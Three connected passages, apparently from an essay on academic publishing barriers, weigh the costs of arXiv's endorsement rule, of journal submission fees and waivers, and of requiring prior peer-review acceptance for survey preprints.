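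The endorsement rule puts a similar burden on outsiders. A doctoral student can ask her supervisor to endorse her, while someone outside academia may have to approach strangers. People who post correct AI-generated solutions to hard mathematical problems are often in that position. Endorsers also don't have to check a newcomer's later papers, so the rule does little to control quality once someone has been endorsed.

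Fees are hardest on authors without research budgets. Fourie cites a study that found fees limit journal choice for less well-funded authors in accounting and finance. In the economics census, 88 journals offered waivers to authors in low-income countries and 18 had a student rate. A waiver based on country doesn't help a poorly funded researcher in a rich country. If many authors qualify for waivers, the journal gets more submissions and less income, so it may have to raise the fee for everyone else.

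Requiring prior acceptance shifts screening work from arXiv's moderators to reviewers at other venues. The rule adds no reviewing when a survey would have gone to a journal anyway, and it saves the moderators some effort. But when authors only wanted to post a survey online, two or three reviewers must now read closely what a moderator would have looked at briefly. Authors also lose the main benefit of a preprint server, which is sharing work before peer review. And because they can keep resubmitting until some journal accepts, a weak survey may still reach arXiv after several sets of reviewers have read it.
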